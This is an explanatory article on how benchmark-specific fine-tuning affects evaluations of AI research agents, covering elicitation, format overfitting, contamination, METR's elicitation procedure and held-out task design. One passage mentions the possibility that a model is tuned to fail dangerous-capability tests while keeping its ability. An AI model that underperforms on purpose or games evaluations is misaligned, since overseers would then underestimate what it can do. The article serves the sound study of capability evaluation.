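# Benchmark-specific training and general research ability in evaluations of AI research agents

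## Why evaluators fine-tune a model before measuring its research ability

An AI research agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run experiments on a computer. Companies and independent evaluators test such agents on research benchmarks, which are sets of machine learning engineering or research tasks graded automatically or with a rubric. Some evaluators first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning on tasks built to resemble those of a particular benchmark is called benchmark-specific training. Evaluators do this because a model's first score can understate what it can do. But the training also changes the model, and a higher score afterwards can have several different causes.

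In *ML-AutoResearch*, for example, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine learning tasks. In one task, the agent must improve a program that learns to play a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Qwen3-4B produced no valid submissions in three runs of this task, or in three runs each of two similar tasks, driving a car up a hill and finding a path through mazes. Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned it on recorded attempts by GPT-5, a much stronger model, at synthetic research tasks. The fine-tuned model produced valid submissions in all nine runs across the three tasks. Its mean Breakout score was 41, close to the 48 scored by Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times its size and was not fine-tuned.

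The same training helped less on a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, where it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.000 to 0.101 on a scale normalized across tasks. The per-task and per-run figures imply that only two of the fifteen runs in that average scored above zero.

The evaluators' result could mean several things about Qwen3-4B as it was before the training (the *starting model*). The model may already have been able to do the work and needed the training only to show it. GPT-5's attempts may have taught it something new. It may merely have got used to MLGym's commands, or it may have seen the answers. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the starting model is will draw a different conclusion in each case.

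### Why a first score can be too low

A language model on its own only produces text. A *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. In the *MLAgentBench* scaffold (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), each prompt contains a list of possible actions, the task description and a record of the last three steps. The model answers with a reflection, a plan, a check of its facts and one action, such as editing a script or running it. The scaffold carries out the action and puts the output into the next prompt. This repeats until the model submits or runs out of time.

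Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that runs the model as an agent. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of GPT-4o with three scaffolds on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The model earned medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of its attempts, depending on the scaffold. The best scaffold, AIDE, was built for Kaggle competitions and kept prompting the model to improve its solution for up to 24 hours. With the other two, the model often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. An evaluator with only the weakest scaffold would have underestimated how often GPT-4o could win medals by a factor of about ten.

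Better prompting does not solve the problem either, because a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tried a second scaffold that removed the option to finish early and told models to work piece by piece. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. These models are old, but an evaluator of any model who has tried three prompts still doesn't know how it would have done with a fourth. Fine-tuning is a way to change a model's working habits directly, without searching for the right prompt.

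### What evaluators are trying to find out

Most of this testing is meant to find out whether AI systems could take over AI research. Wijk, Lin and colleagues write in *RE-Bench* that several developers and governments want advance warning of that ability, so that security and deployment safeguards can be in place when it arrives. Underestimating a model is therefore worse than overestimating it, because the warning could come too late. People who might misuse a model, or build on it, will also try more than the evaluator's first prompt.

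The evaluation organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, set out the reasoning in example guidelines of March 2024, now of mostly historical interest. It gave three reasons for measuring an enhanced model:

- Somebody may modify the model later. The developer may release its weights, a thief may take them, or the developer's own employees may fine-tune it.
- Even if the weights stay safe, nobody can easily put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools will achieve once a great many users are trying.
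- An outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active effort by the evaluator makes that trick harder.

METR's guidelines are meant to estimate what a model might achieve with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort", without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work in advance. They call for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. The evaluator then works on a *development set*, the tasks open for training and tuning, and sorts the remaining failures by how easily more effort would fix them. The final measurement uses a reserved *test set*. A *held-out task* is one not used in training or tuning. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, METR treats this as a possible sign of overfitting.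 METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

For *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed companies' public reports and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task. He could not tell from its reports whether it was doing so. Companies may have run tests they did not report, so this is weak evidence of what they did. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that when his team began planning such evaluations in 2022, he had warned that they would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them.

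### Two ways of training an agent

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate given examples of good behaviour. The examples usually come from a *teacher model*, which is in most cases stronger than the student. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 555 working research tasks, each with a dataset, some starter code and a scoring script, and then attempt them many times over. They collected about 34,000 attempts, threw out the poor ones and the very long ones, and kept 17,000. Each attempt is a sequence of observations *o* (file contents, error messages), pieces of reasoning *h* and actions *a*. Training adjusts the student π to make this sum as small as possible:

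−Σₜ log π(hₜ, aₜ | o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁)

The objective trains the student to assign high probability to the teacher's thoughts and actions at every step *t*, given everything that happened before it. It has no term for whether the student's own code works. The researchers use the scores earlier, to choose which attempts to keep.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding those that score well. It needs no teacher, but it does need a meaningful score on every task. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) provides an environment for both this kind of training and supervised fine-tuning, and bases the reward on human leaderboards. A submission that would have ranked *p* among *N* entries earns 1 − *p*/*N*, so 200th place out of 1,000 earns 0.8. Kaggle competitions have a public and a private leaderboard, and the reward averages the scores from the two. If every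 attempt at a task earns zero, as all of Qwen3-4B's did on Breakout, the algorithm has no better attempt to favor.

### The benchmarks

Three of the relevant benchmarks, MLE-bench, DSBench and MLE-Dojo, consist of Kaggle competitions. MLE-bench has 75. In each, the agent receives the description and the data, trains its own models and submits a file of predictions. Its score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entrants. The Lite subset consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions, where an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Chan and colleagues set aside seven further competitions for development.

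DSBench has 74 competitions in which the agent does similar data science work. According to Chan and colleagues, its makers generated the tasks automatically from a template and dropped any competition whose data did not fit, which made the collection less varied.

MLE-Dojo combines competitions from MLE-bench and DSBench with 75 newly collected ones. Qiang and colleagues removed duplicates and split the remaining tasks, a little over 200, into 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The agent writes and runs code over a limited number of steps, and its score comes from the leaderboard formula above. Only 75 of the competitions are new, so at least 75 of the training tasks must come from the two older benchmarks. A model trained on MLE-Dojo therefore can't be tested on both of those benchmarks in full without seeing tasks it trained on.

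MLAgentBench has 13 tasks, some from Kaggle and others from research datasets. Most provide starter code, and a run succeeds if the agent improves on the baseline by at least 10%. Huang and colleagues' best agent succeeded every time on a well-known house-price dataset but in at most a quarter of runs on recent Kaggle challenges. The newer tasks may be harder, or the older ones may have appeared often in the model's training data.

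MLGym (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also has 13 tasks, including image classification, language modelling, game theory and reinforcement learning. The agent starts from a baseline program and tries to beat it, and each task has its own metric. To combine these metrics, evaluators use the area under a performance profile. For each factor τ, the profile gives the share of tasks on which a model comes within that factor of the best model compared. The score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. It can also change little when results on individual tasks change a lot. Qwen3-4B's score rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after training, while three of its tasks went from no valid runs to a full set.

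PaperBench is closer to the work researchers do. The agent gets one of 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and must write code from scratch to reproduce its results. A language model grades the work against a rubric written with one of the paper's authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items across the 20 papers, and the score is the weighted share of items passed.

RE-Bench has seven environments, with tasks such as speeding up graphics-processor code or fitting a scaling law. The agent gets a starting solution, one to six powerful processors and a way to score its own progress. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts under the same conditions. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the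 best agent. That comparison used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how current models compare with experts.

### What the gain could mean

If Qwen3-4B could already write a decent Breakout learner, then the fine-tuning was *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, tools or training. The ability was a *latent capability*, one the model had but did not show in its ordinary behaviour. In that case, the first score understated the starting model's ability, and other people with access to the weights might bring out the same ability with modest effort. Cai and colleagues' analysis of failed runs lends this some support. The untrained models mostly got stuck making one useless edit after another until they hit their limits, while the trained ones mostly escaped these loops. Escaping them doesn't obviously require new knowledge of machine learning.

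*Teaching* is training that gives a model an ability that no reasonable effort could have elicited before. If that is what happened, the earlier score of zero was correct, and the later score belongs to a different, better model. The later score would measure how much training on 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts can improve a small model. A safety assessor should still care, since whoever steals the weights may also have a strong teacher model, but the assessor would then have to ask what the training cost and who could repeat it.

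*Format overfitting* is a gain that comes from familiarity with a benchmark's interface, files and scoring, and disappears when these change. It is a concern here because the synthetic tasks ran inside MLGym, with the same commands and submission method as the test. Such a gain would be almost no evidence of research ability. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the format may have contributed, but they cite MLAgentBench and one other benchmark as evidence of *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks in a stated way. For Qwen3-4B, the MLAgentBench evidence is those two runs. The evidence for the 14B model is stronger, since it improved from 0.126 to 0.420, though with wide variation between runs.

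*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close copies in a model's training data. If it occurred here, the passing score would measure recall. Cai and colleagues found no eight-word sequence shared between their synthetic tasks and the two main benchmarks, and only six of the 555 tasks were even moderately similar to a test task. They checked only the fine-tuning data. Qwen3's original training data very probably included discussion of such standard exercises, but the model still failed before fine-tuning, so that earlier exposure can't explain the rise by itself. It could explain the rise together with elicitation, if fine-tuning made memorized material usable.

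The same training run can also improve a model's results on some tasks and worsen them on others. On two game-theory tasks, Qwen3-4B made valid submissions in every run before the training, yet its average reward still rose from 1.45 to 1.80 on one and from 2.63 to 3.39 on the other, so the gains can't be explained by more submissions being accepted. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, all the runs were valid before and after the training, but accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.54.

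## What a gain after fine-tuning can consist of

When an agent's score rises after fine-tuning, the gain usually has more than one cause. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored higher on MLGym partly because it made more valid submissions and partly because it played two games better. To interpret a gain, an evaluator has to separate the causes and ask which would also improve scores on new tasks. Much of the evidence is in the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote, ran and saw.

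| Part of the gain | What changes in the transcripts | New tasks on which it should persist |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions and tool use | Fewer malformed commands, missing files and misnamed columns, with the same choice of methods as before | Tasks with the same commands and submission rules |
| Working habits | The agent checks results before submitting, reads error messages, stops repeating failed edits and uses more of its time | Most long tasks, provided the same habits pay off there |
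| Skill at one kind of task | The agent turns early to a recipe that suits the benchmark, such as averaging several models' predictions in a Kaggle contest | Other tasks of that kind |
| General research skill | The choice of the next experiment depends on the last result, and the agent drops ideas that the results count against | Tasks with a different subject, format and length |
| Remembered answers | A finished solution appears with little exploration | Only the leaked tasks and close copies of them |

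General research skill is the hardest of these to recognise. A model trained on GPT-5's reasoning may write that a rising validation loss means overfitting because GPT-5 often did, even if the remark has no effect on what the model does next. An evaluator could check for an effect by changing an experiment's result halfway through a run and seeing whether the agent's next step changes.

The parts also depend on one another. An agent that never gets a program to run has no results to reason about, so any research skill it has can't show until its tool use improves.

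### How much of a medal rate comes from valid submissions

Valid submissions are the easiest part to separate, because the grader records them. Take an invented example. An agent tries 100 Kaggle tasks once each before fine-tuning and once each afterwards. Its valid submissions rise from 50 to 90 and its medals from 10 to 25. Only a valid submission can win a medal, so the medal rate is a product:

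medal rate = valid-submission rate × medals per valid submission

The medal rate is the validity rate times the medal rate per valid submission, which gives 50% × 20% = 10% before the training and 90% × 27.8% = 25% afterwards. The medal rate is 2.5 times as high, but the rate per valid submission has risen only from 20% to about 28%. If only validity had changed, the medal rate would have reached 90% × 20% = 18%, so validity accounts for 8 of the 15 points gained. If the change in quality is counted first, at the old validity rate, quality accounts for about 4 points and validity for the other 11. Validity therefore explains between about half and three quarters of the gain, depending on the order of the calculation.

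This proves that the headline figure overstates how much the submissions improved, but the improvement could still have been large, because the two rates per valid submission cover different sets of tasks. If the agent still submits validly on its original 50 tasks and wins only 2 medals on 40 harder ones it has added, it must have won 23 on the original 50, raising its success there from 20% to 46%. If the 40 added tasks were instead easy and brought in all 15 extra medals, the agent did no better than before on the original 50. The totals are the same in both cases, so only a task-by-task comparison can distinguish them.

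Chance could also easily explain the rise in medals per submission, from 10 in 50 to 25 in 90, because the difference is about as large as its standard error. The rise from 10 to 25 medals in 100 attempts is probably not due to chance.

The valid-submission rate reflects engineering ability as well as familiarity with the format. A submission can fail because a column is misnamed or because the agent couldn't get a large model to train within the memory limit. A valid submission, meanwhile, may have improved only because the agent worked on it for longer.

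*MLExpert* (2026) reports a gain that could come from more valid submissions, better submissions, or both. After a model was trained for machine learning engineering, its medal rate on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite rose from 37.88% to 72.73%. Tasks without a valid submission counted as no medal. More valid submissions could explain the whole rise only if the starting model's valid-submission rate was 52% or lower, since the trained model's rate can't exceed 100%. If the starting rate was higher, the submissions themselves got better on average. The share of medals that were gold also rose, from 60% to 69%, which is weak evidence of better submissions.

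*The FM Agent* (2025) reports valid submissions on 96.89% of MLE-bench tasks, so any large improvement on its results would have to come from something other than more valid submissions. For weaker models, training may favor validity. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the reward is the submission's score if it is valid and −10 if it is invalid. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving from an invalid submission to the worst valid one therefore increases the reward ten times as much as moving from the worst valid one to the best.

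Medals are also a coarse measure of quality. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest in which 150 teams share a perfect score, so a submission scoring 0.99996 beats nearly 88% of the entries but wins no medal. It also compares two agents. The first won gold twice as often (11.8% against 5.9%), but the second made valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and beat a larger share of human entries on average, by 10.4 percentage points. Reporting only one of these figures could therefore make either agent look better. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) avoids this by listing valid submissions, above-median results and each kind of medal separately.

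### METR's three classes of failure

Another way to understand a gain is to look at which failures the training removed. METR's guidelines sort failures into "spurious" ones, "real" ones and "tradeoffs".

A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. A little training, a scaffold change or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. For example, the scaffold might cut off half of a research task's instructions. The agent might claim that it can't run code, write a plan and leave the experiments to the user, or submit an unchecked model after ten minutes of a 24-hour budget. Such mistakes tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them.

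Fixing a spurious failure counts as elicitation because the fix contains nothing about how to solve the task. If a reminder that 23 hours remain turns a failed Kaggle run into a medal, the agent still created the features, chose the model and did the debugging itself, and it could do those things before the reminder. The fix also takes little effort, so other users of the model would probably find it.

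METR lets evaluators repair a spurious failure, even during the final test, by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success. The last option seems too generous for long research tasks, because an agent that gets past one trivial error may meet a serious one later. But if evaluators leave many spurious failures in place, the score is only a lower limit on the agent's ability. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on autonomy and AI research tasks, neither did better than the best public model it had evaluated, yet METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities.

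A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. An agent may misunderstand a technical idea, such as why leaked test information has inflated its validation score. It may lose track of a result it saw twenty steps earlier, or misjudge how long training will take, in either direction. Evaluators should try to train these failures away on the development tasks, but they do not correct any that appear in the final test. If training removes a failure, the classification doesn't show whether it taught the model a new skill or drew out a skill it already had.

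Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to correct for one kind of task, but the correction may hurt the agent on another. One agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Another drops each approach too soon, and training it to persist may make it stick with bad ones. Training on one benchmark leads to overfitting here because it sets these balances to whatever that benchmark rewards. If every training task supplies a working baseline and allows little time, small, quick edits to the baseline will score best, and the agent will learn to make them habitually. That habit would work poorly on PaperBench, where the agent has to write everything from scratch. A test set drawn from the training benchmark won't expose the problem, because the habit also helps on that benchmark's unseen tasks.

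METR applies the same reasoning to tools. Its guidelines treat a browser tool's failure to display one web page correctly as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because special code for that page would not help anywhere else.

Before its training, Qwen3-4B mostly got stuck repeating useless edits, which could fit two of METR's classes. METR lists choosing the same unhelpful action over and over as a spurious failure, and pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff. If the repeated edits were a spurious failure, the training removed a bad habit that would have hurt the model everywhere. If they reflected a tradeoff, the training may have tuned the model's persistence to suit MLGym. METR had not tested whether its three classes are distinct in practice, and in this case only results on different tasks could show which class applies.

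### Giving every model the same training

Familiarity with a test also distorts comparisons between models, since some are better prepared for it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with older models and short questions in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. "Training on the test task" is their term for using knowledge of an evaluation during training, for example by adding quiz questions to the training data. It differs from contamination because the training data need not include any of the actual test questions. Developers have since made the practice more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

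Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, meaning models without later training as assistants, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, about when developers began to report adding such material, and fitted this equation:

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

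Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used for the original training, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log *C* reaches the threshold *cₑ*, then rises with slope α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The remedy has four steps:

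1. Collect data that resemble the test task but leave out the test questions. The researchers used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics examples.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same data, in this case for three passes.
3. Train for long enough that more practice would add little, so that a model with earlier practice no longer has a head start.
4. Test all the models again and compare them at equal computation.

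The older models gained far more from this training than the newer ones, and afterward the difference between the two groups was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. To check the method, the researchers also fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they trained both groups further on the same data, the lead shrank to less than a point.

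Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found good evidence that much of the newer models' advantage depended on the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, the usual scoring measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Leaked answers would be a poor explanation for this difference, since the questions were the same in both formats.

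The training also affected emergence, the pattern in which models score near chance up to a certain size and then improve sharply. On MMLU, the older models began to improve at about 10²² arithmetic operations of original training, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. So part of what had looked like a sudden new ability in larger models was something smaller models could also do after some practice with the task.

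The practice data have to fit the test fairly closely. MMLU Pro has ten answer options, while most of the practice questions had four, and practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended the method to 24 benchmarks, giving 61 models the same training for each one. The average agreement between pairs of benchmarks on the order of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of these benchmarks were multiple-choice, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers call what they measured "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend measuring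 it alongside ordinary performance.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 practice examples and found that its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the examples. They therefore replaced these examples with reinforcement learning on a single solved example, followed by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The second stage rewards the model when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

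In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models received the new treatment, the gap almost disappeared. The 27-point figure comes largely from the original papers, so differences in testing conditions may have contributed to it. The exception, which matters more for research agents, was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on the output of a much stronger teacher. It kept a consistent lead, which Wang and Heckel take as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning and not only familiarity with the task.

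### Whether equal training would work for research agents

The training data that Cai and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B also came from a stronger model, GPT-5. A multiple-choice question and its answer give a model little besides practice in answering such questions. A recorded attempt by GPT-5 at a research task contains the right commands, but also a plan, a choice of algorithm and a way of finding bugs. Training every agent on the same attempts would make them equally familiar with the interface, but it would also teach them some of the research ability that the evaluator wants to measure.

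Equal training might teach some models more than others. On MLAgentBench, Cai and colleagues' training raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model nearly three times as much as that of the 4-billion-parameter one, and the gap between them grew from 0.126 to 0.319. The larger model may have had more hidden ability to bring out, or it may have learned faster from GPT-5. The scores would be the same either way, so equal training doesn't show what either model could do beforehand. It can still help an assessor who wants to know which model would be more capable after a thief fine-tuned it.

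With reinforcement learning, even the amount of training is hard to equalize. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used only 12 Kaggle tasks, chosen because Qwen2.5-3B could produce at least one valid solution to each in a batch of 128 attempts. Without any valid solutions, the model would have had nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts and one that almost never succeeds can train for the same number of steps but get very different amounts of useful feedback.

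The third step of the remedy, training until more practice adds little, is also far harder to carry out. The mathematics models had 600,000 examples, while MLE-Dojo has 150 training tasks, each of which can require different methods. Wang and Heckel's approach needs no large practice set, but they had not yet tried it on agents, and they warn that majority voting is a poor guide for writing code because agreement between attempts doesn't reliably show that a program is correct.

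The change of format on ARC and HellaSwag may be more useful to copy than the training. The researchers gave the same models the same questions in two formats, and the newer models led only in the multiple-choice one, which tied their lead to the format without any further training. For a research benchmark, an evaluator could give both the starting model and the fine-tuned model a tool that checks the submission file and repairs its layout. If this closed most of the gap between them, the training had mainly taught the model to submit properly. If the gap stayed, faulty files were not the main cause, but working habits, skill at one kind of task or remembered answers still could be.

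## How to choose held-out tasks

An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a gain by testing both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on held-out tasks. How much those tasks should differ from the training tasks depends on the claim. Other Kaggle contests are a fair test of whether a model got better at Kaggle contests, but testing a claim about research ability requires tasks that don't look like Kaggle contests.

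*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that the wider the range of work an agent is supposed to handle, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks. By that standard, only 5 of the 17 agent benchmarks in its survey had suitable held-out material or plans to add it. Its main example is STeP, an agent that topped the leaderboard with 35.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP's developers had written routines for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, the agent found a user's profile by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the web address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Fine-tuning can give a model similar shortcuts, which are harder to spot in its weights than in a program.

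### A ladder of distance

The table lists seven kinds of test, roughly in order of distance from the training tasks. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, so a run with a new seed is just another attempt at the same task.

| What changes | Example | Explanation of a gain that this rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Another attempt at a training task | One lucky run | Remembered solutions to the training tasks, and all the explanations below |
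| The tasks, within one benchmark | MLE-Dojo's 50 evaluation tasks, after training on its other 150 | Remembered solutions to the training tasks | Leaked answers to the new tasks, familiar commands and scoring, Kaggle recipes |
| The benchmark, with the same format | MLE-bench, after training on Kaggle contests outside it | Quirks in how one benchmark's makers chose and described their tasks | Leaked answers, a familiar submission format, Kaggle recipes |
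| The scaffold, with the same tasks | Training tasks run in AIDE instead of the original scaffold | Familiarity with one set of commands and prompts | Remembered solutions, Kaggle recipes |
| The format and the grader | MLAgentBench, after training inside MLGym | Familiarity with one submission method, and tricks that fool one scorer | Skill at improving a supplied baseline, working habits |
| The kind of research work | PaperBench, after training on Kaggle contests | Recipes for one kind of task | Working habits, recall of published work |
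| Whether a published answer exists | A follow-up experiment that nobody has published | Recall of a published solution | Working habits, skill at satisfying a rubric |

This order is only rough. When the same tasks are run in another scaffold, the agent can still use solutions it remembers, so in that respect this is a weaker test than new tasks from the same benchmark. But it takes little work and changes only the scaffold. The evaluator needs repeated runs, because two scaffolds can give different scores by chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used 2,160 runs per task to separate differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. It analyzed each task separately, because pooling the raw scores would have confused differences in task difficulty with differences between configurations.

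The more distant tests change several things at once. If a gain persists, the evaluator can rule out several explanations, but if it disappears, any of the changes could be responsible. Running several tests helps show where the gain shrinks. Suppose a model trained on Kaggle contests gains 20 points on new contests, 18 points when the scaffold changes too, and 1 point on PaperBench. The model has probably learned to do Kaggle work. If the gain had fallen to 3 points in the new scaffold, most of it would have come from familiarity with the old scaffold.

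*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test material by environment as well as by task. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on synthetic tasks that ran inside MLGym, so testing that model on MLGym would not meet this standard.

### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's guidelines of 2024 give the fullest instructions for using a development set and a test set:

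1. Give the model basic training in using tools and following instructions, along with the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on the development set and sort its failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. Repair the spurious ones. Try to remove the others by training the model or improving the scaffold.
3. Repeat this until no spurious failures remain unrepaired and the evaluators have dealt with every major type of failure. They may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes, if new types of failure keep appearing.
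4. Run the model on the test set. Repair any spurious failures that appear there, but leave the real ones.
5. Write a report that explains why each test run fell short of the best possible score, and declare that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically.

Evaluators need to decide how to handle tradeoffs before the final test. They can repair tradeoffs wherever they appear, including on the test set, or they can try to train them away on the development set and count any that return in the final test as failures. Otherwise, they could wait until they see a disappointing test run to decide whether its failure should count.

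METR also suggests, in a footnote, collecting training data from a separate set of tasks. The model then hasn't trained directly on the development set, so that set remains useful for checking whether the training worked.

An outside reviewer can check the work by reading transcripts of the test runs. Each failed run should have an explanation, and the evaluators should have had a good reason for not fixing the problem. It may never have appeared during development, training may have failed to remove it, a fix may have worked only on the development set, or the problem may have remained after the evaluators dealt with the five biggest ones. For example, it is acceptable for an agent to misjudge how long a network will take to train despite training on that problem, but not to quit after ten minutes as it did throughout development. This part of the review mostly protects against scores that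 are too low. METR adds that the evaluators' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should not reduce the total score.

A development score well above the test score is a stronger sign of overfitting if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. When evaluators suspect overfitting, METR recommends also testing an agent that is less heavily tuned to the development set. Suppose a lightly tuned agent scores 40% on the development set and 30% on the test set, and further tuning raises these scores to 60% and 35%. The gap grows from 10 points to 25, but the extra tuning still helps on unseen tasks. If the heavily tuned agent had instead scored 24% on the test set, the extra tuning would have made it worse at new tasks, and the lightly tuned agent's 30% would be a better estimate of what the model can do.

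Other warning signs concern the tasks themselves. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at one task may be interpreting unclear instructions in different ways or sometimes making a lucky guess. Success on very hard tasks can also be a sign of guessing.

These checks can't detect format overfitting if the development and test tasks come from the same collection. The development and test scores can match, and comparison with the less fitted agent won't show a problem, so the evaluator has to add a test with a different format.

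### Training tasks that are too close or too far away

Held-out tasks can also be too different from the training tasks to be informative. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem at each extreme. If the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires, the agent can improve by copying it. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement isn't evidence that the agent can't learn, because it had nothing useful to carry over.

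GDPevo is a benchmark of 240 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. The tasks come in 24 groups of five training tasks and five test tasks, and each group is set in one simulated organisation. The AI agents that generated the benchmark broke each organisation's procedures into small rules that a model could not know in advance, such as how long one company treats an invoice as valid. Each training task uses some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, one training task might give priority to sponsors and another might apply a blacklist, while a test task requires both. An agent can't succeed by copying a whole training solution, but it has had a chance to learn every rule it needs.

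The agents in this experiment wrote notes after the training tasks, and a fresh copy of the agent read the notes before the test. The agents' weights were not updated. When Claude Opus 4.8 could see the correct answers to the training tasks, its notes raised its average test score from 50.6% to 67.1%.

Notes could also lower scores on new tasks. On a group of tasks about court records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks with its notes. On the test tasks, it scored 39.8% with the notes and 48.4% without them. An evaluator who had only repeated the training tasks would have concluded that the notes worked. The model had recorded what to do but not when to do it. For example, certain fees did not appear in several of the training answers, so the model listed them in its notes as fees never to charge.

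The average gains are less informative than they look, because Zhou and colleagues selected for them. They kept a group only if a trial agent running on GPT-5.5 scored roughly 40% to 60% without training and then improved by about 10 to 30 points after seeing the training answers. This selection largely determined GPT-5.5's reported average gain of 15 points. Individual failures, such as the one on court records, are better evidence of how learning from a few tasks can go wrong.

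A designer of research tests could borrow the method by listing the skills that each test task requires and the training tasks that exercise them. One training task might reward noticing that the validation data contain copies of training examples, and another might reward abandoning a hopeless experiment early. A test task on a different subject would then require both skills. But while a company's made-up invoice rule can't appear in a model's earlier training data, discussions of contaminated validation data probably do for any large model. If a model starts checking for contamination after fine-tuning, the training may have taught the skill or only elicited it, and the design of the tasks can't show which.

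### Problems with no published answer

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) collects 15 open research problems from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent receives an existing paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work that, as far as the scientist knows, nobody has published. The agent has to run the experiments and write a new paper. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems are exploratory like this one, so the agent has no single score to improve and has to work out which experiment would answer the question. It may search the internet, since there should be no solution to find.

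The tasks have no reference answer, so the scientists set the grading conditions in advance, in two rubrics that the agent can read. One covers integrity, for instance whether every number in the paper can be traced to a log. The other covers completeness and whether the work meets the scientist's standard. A submission is valid only if it passes every item in both. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and an item passed if at least three verdicts were positive.

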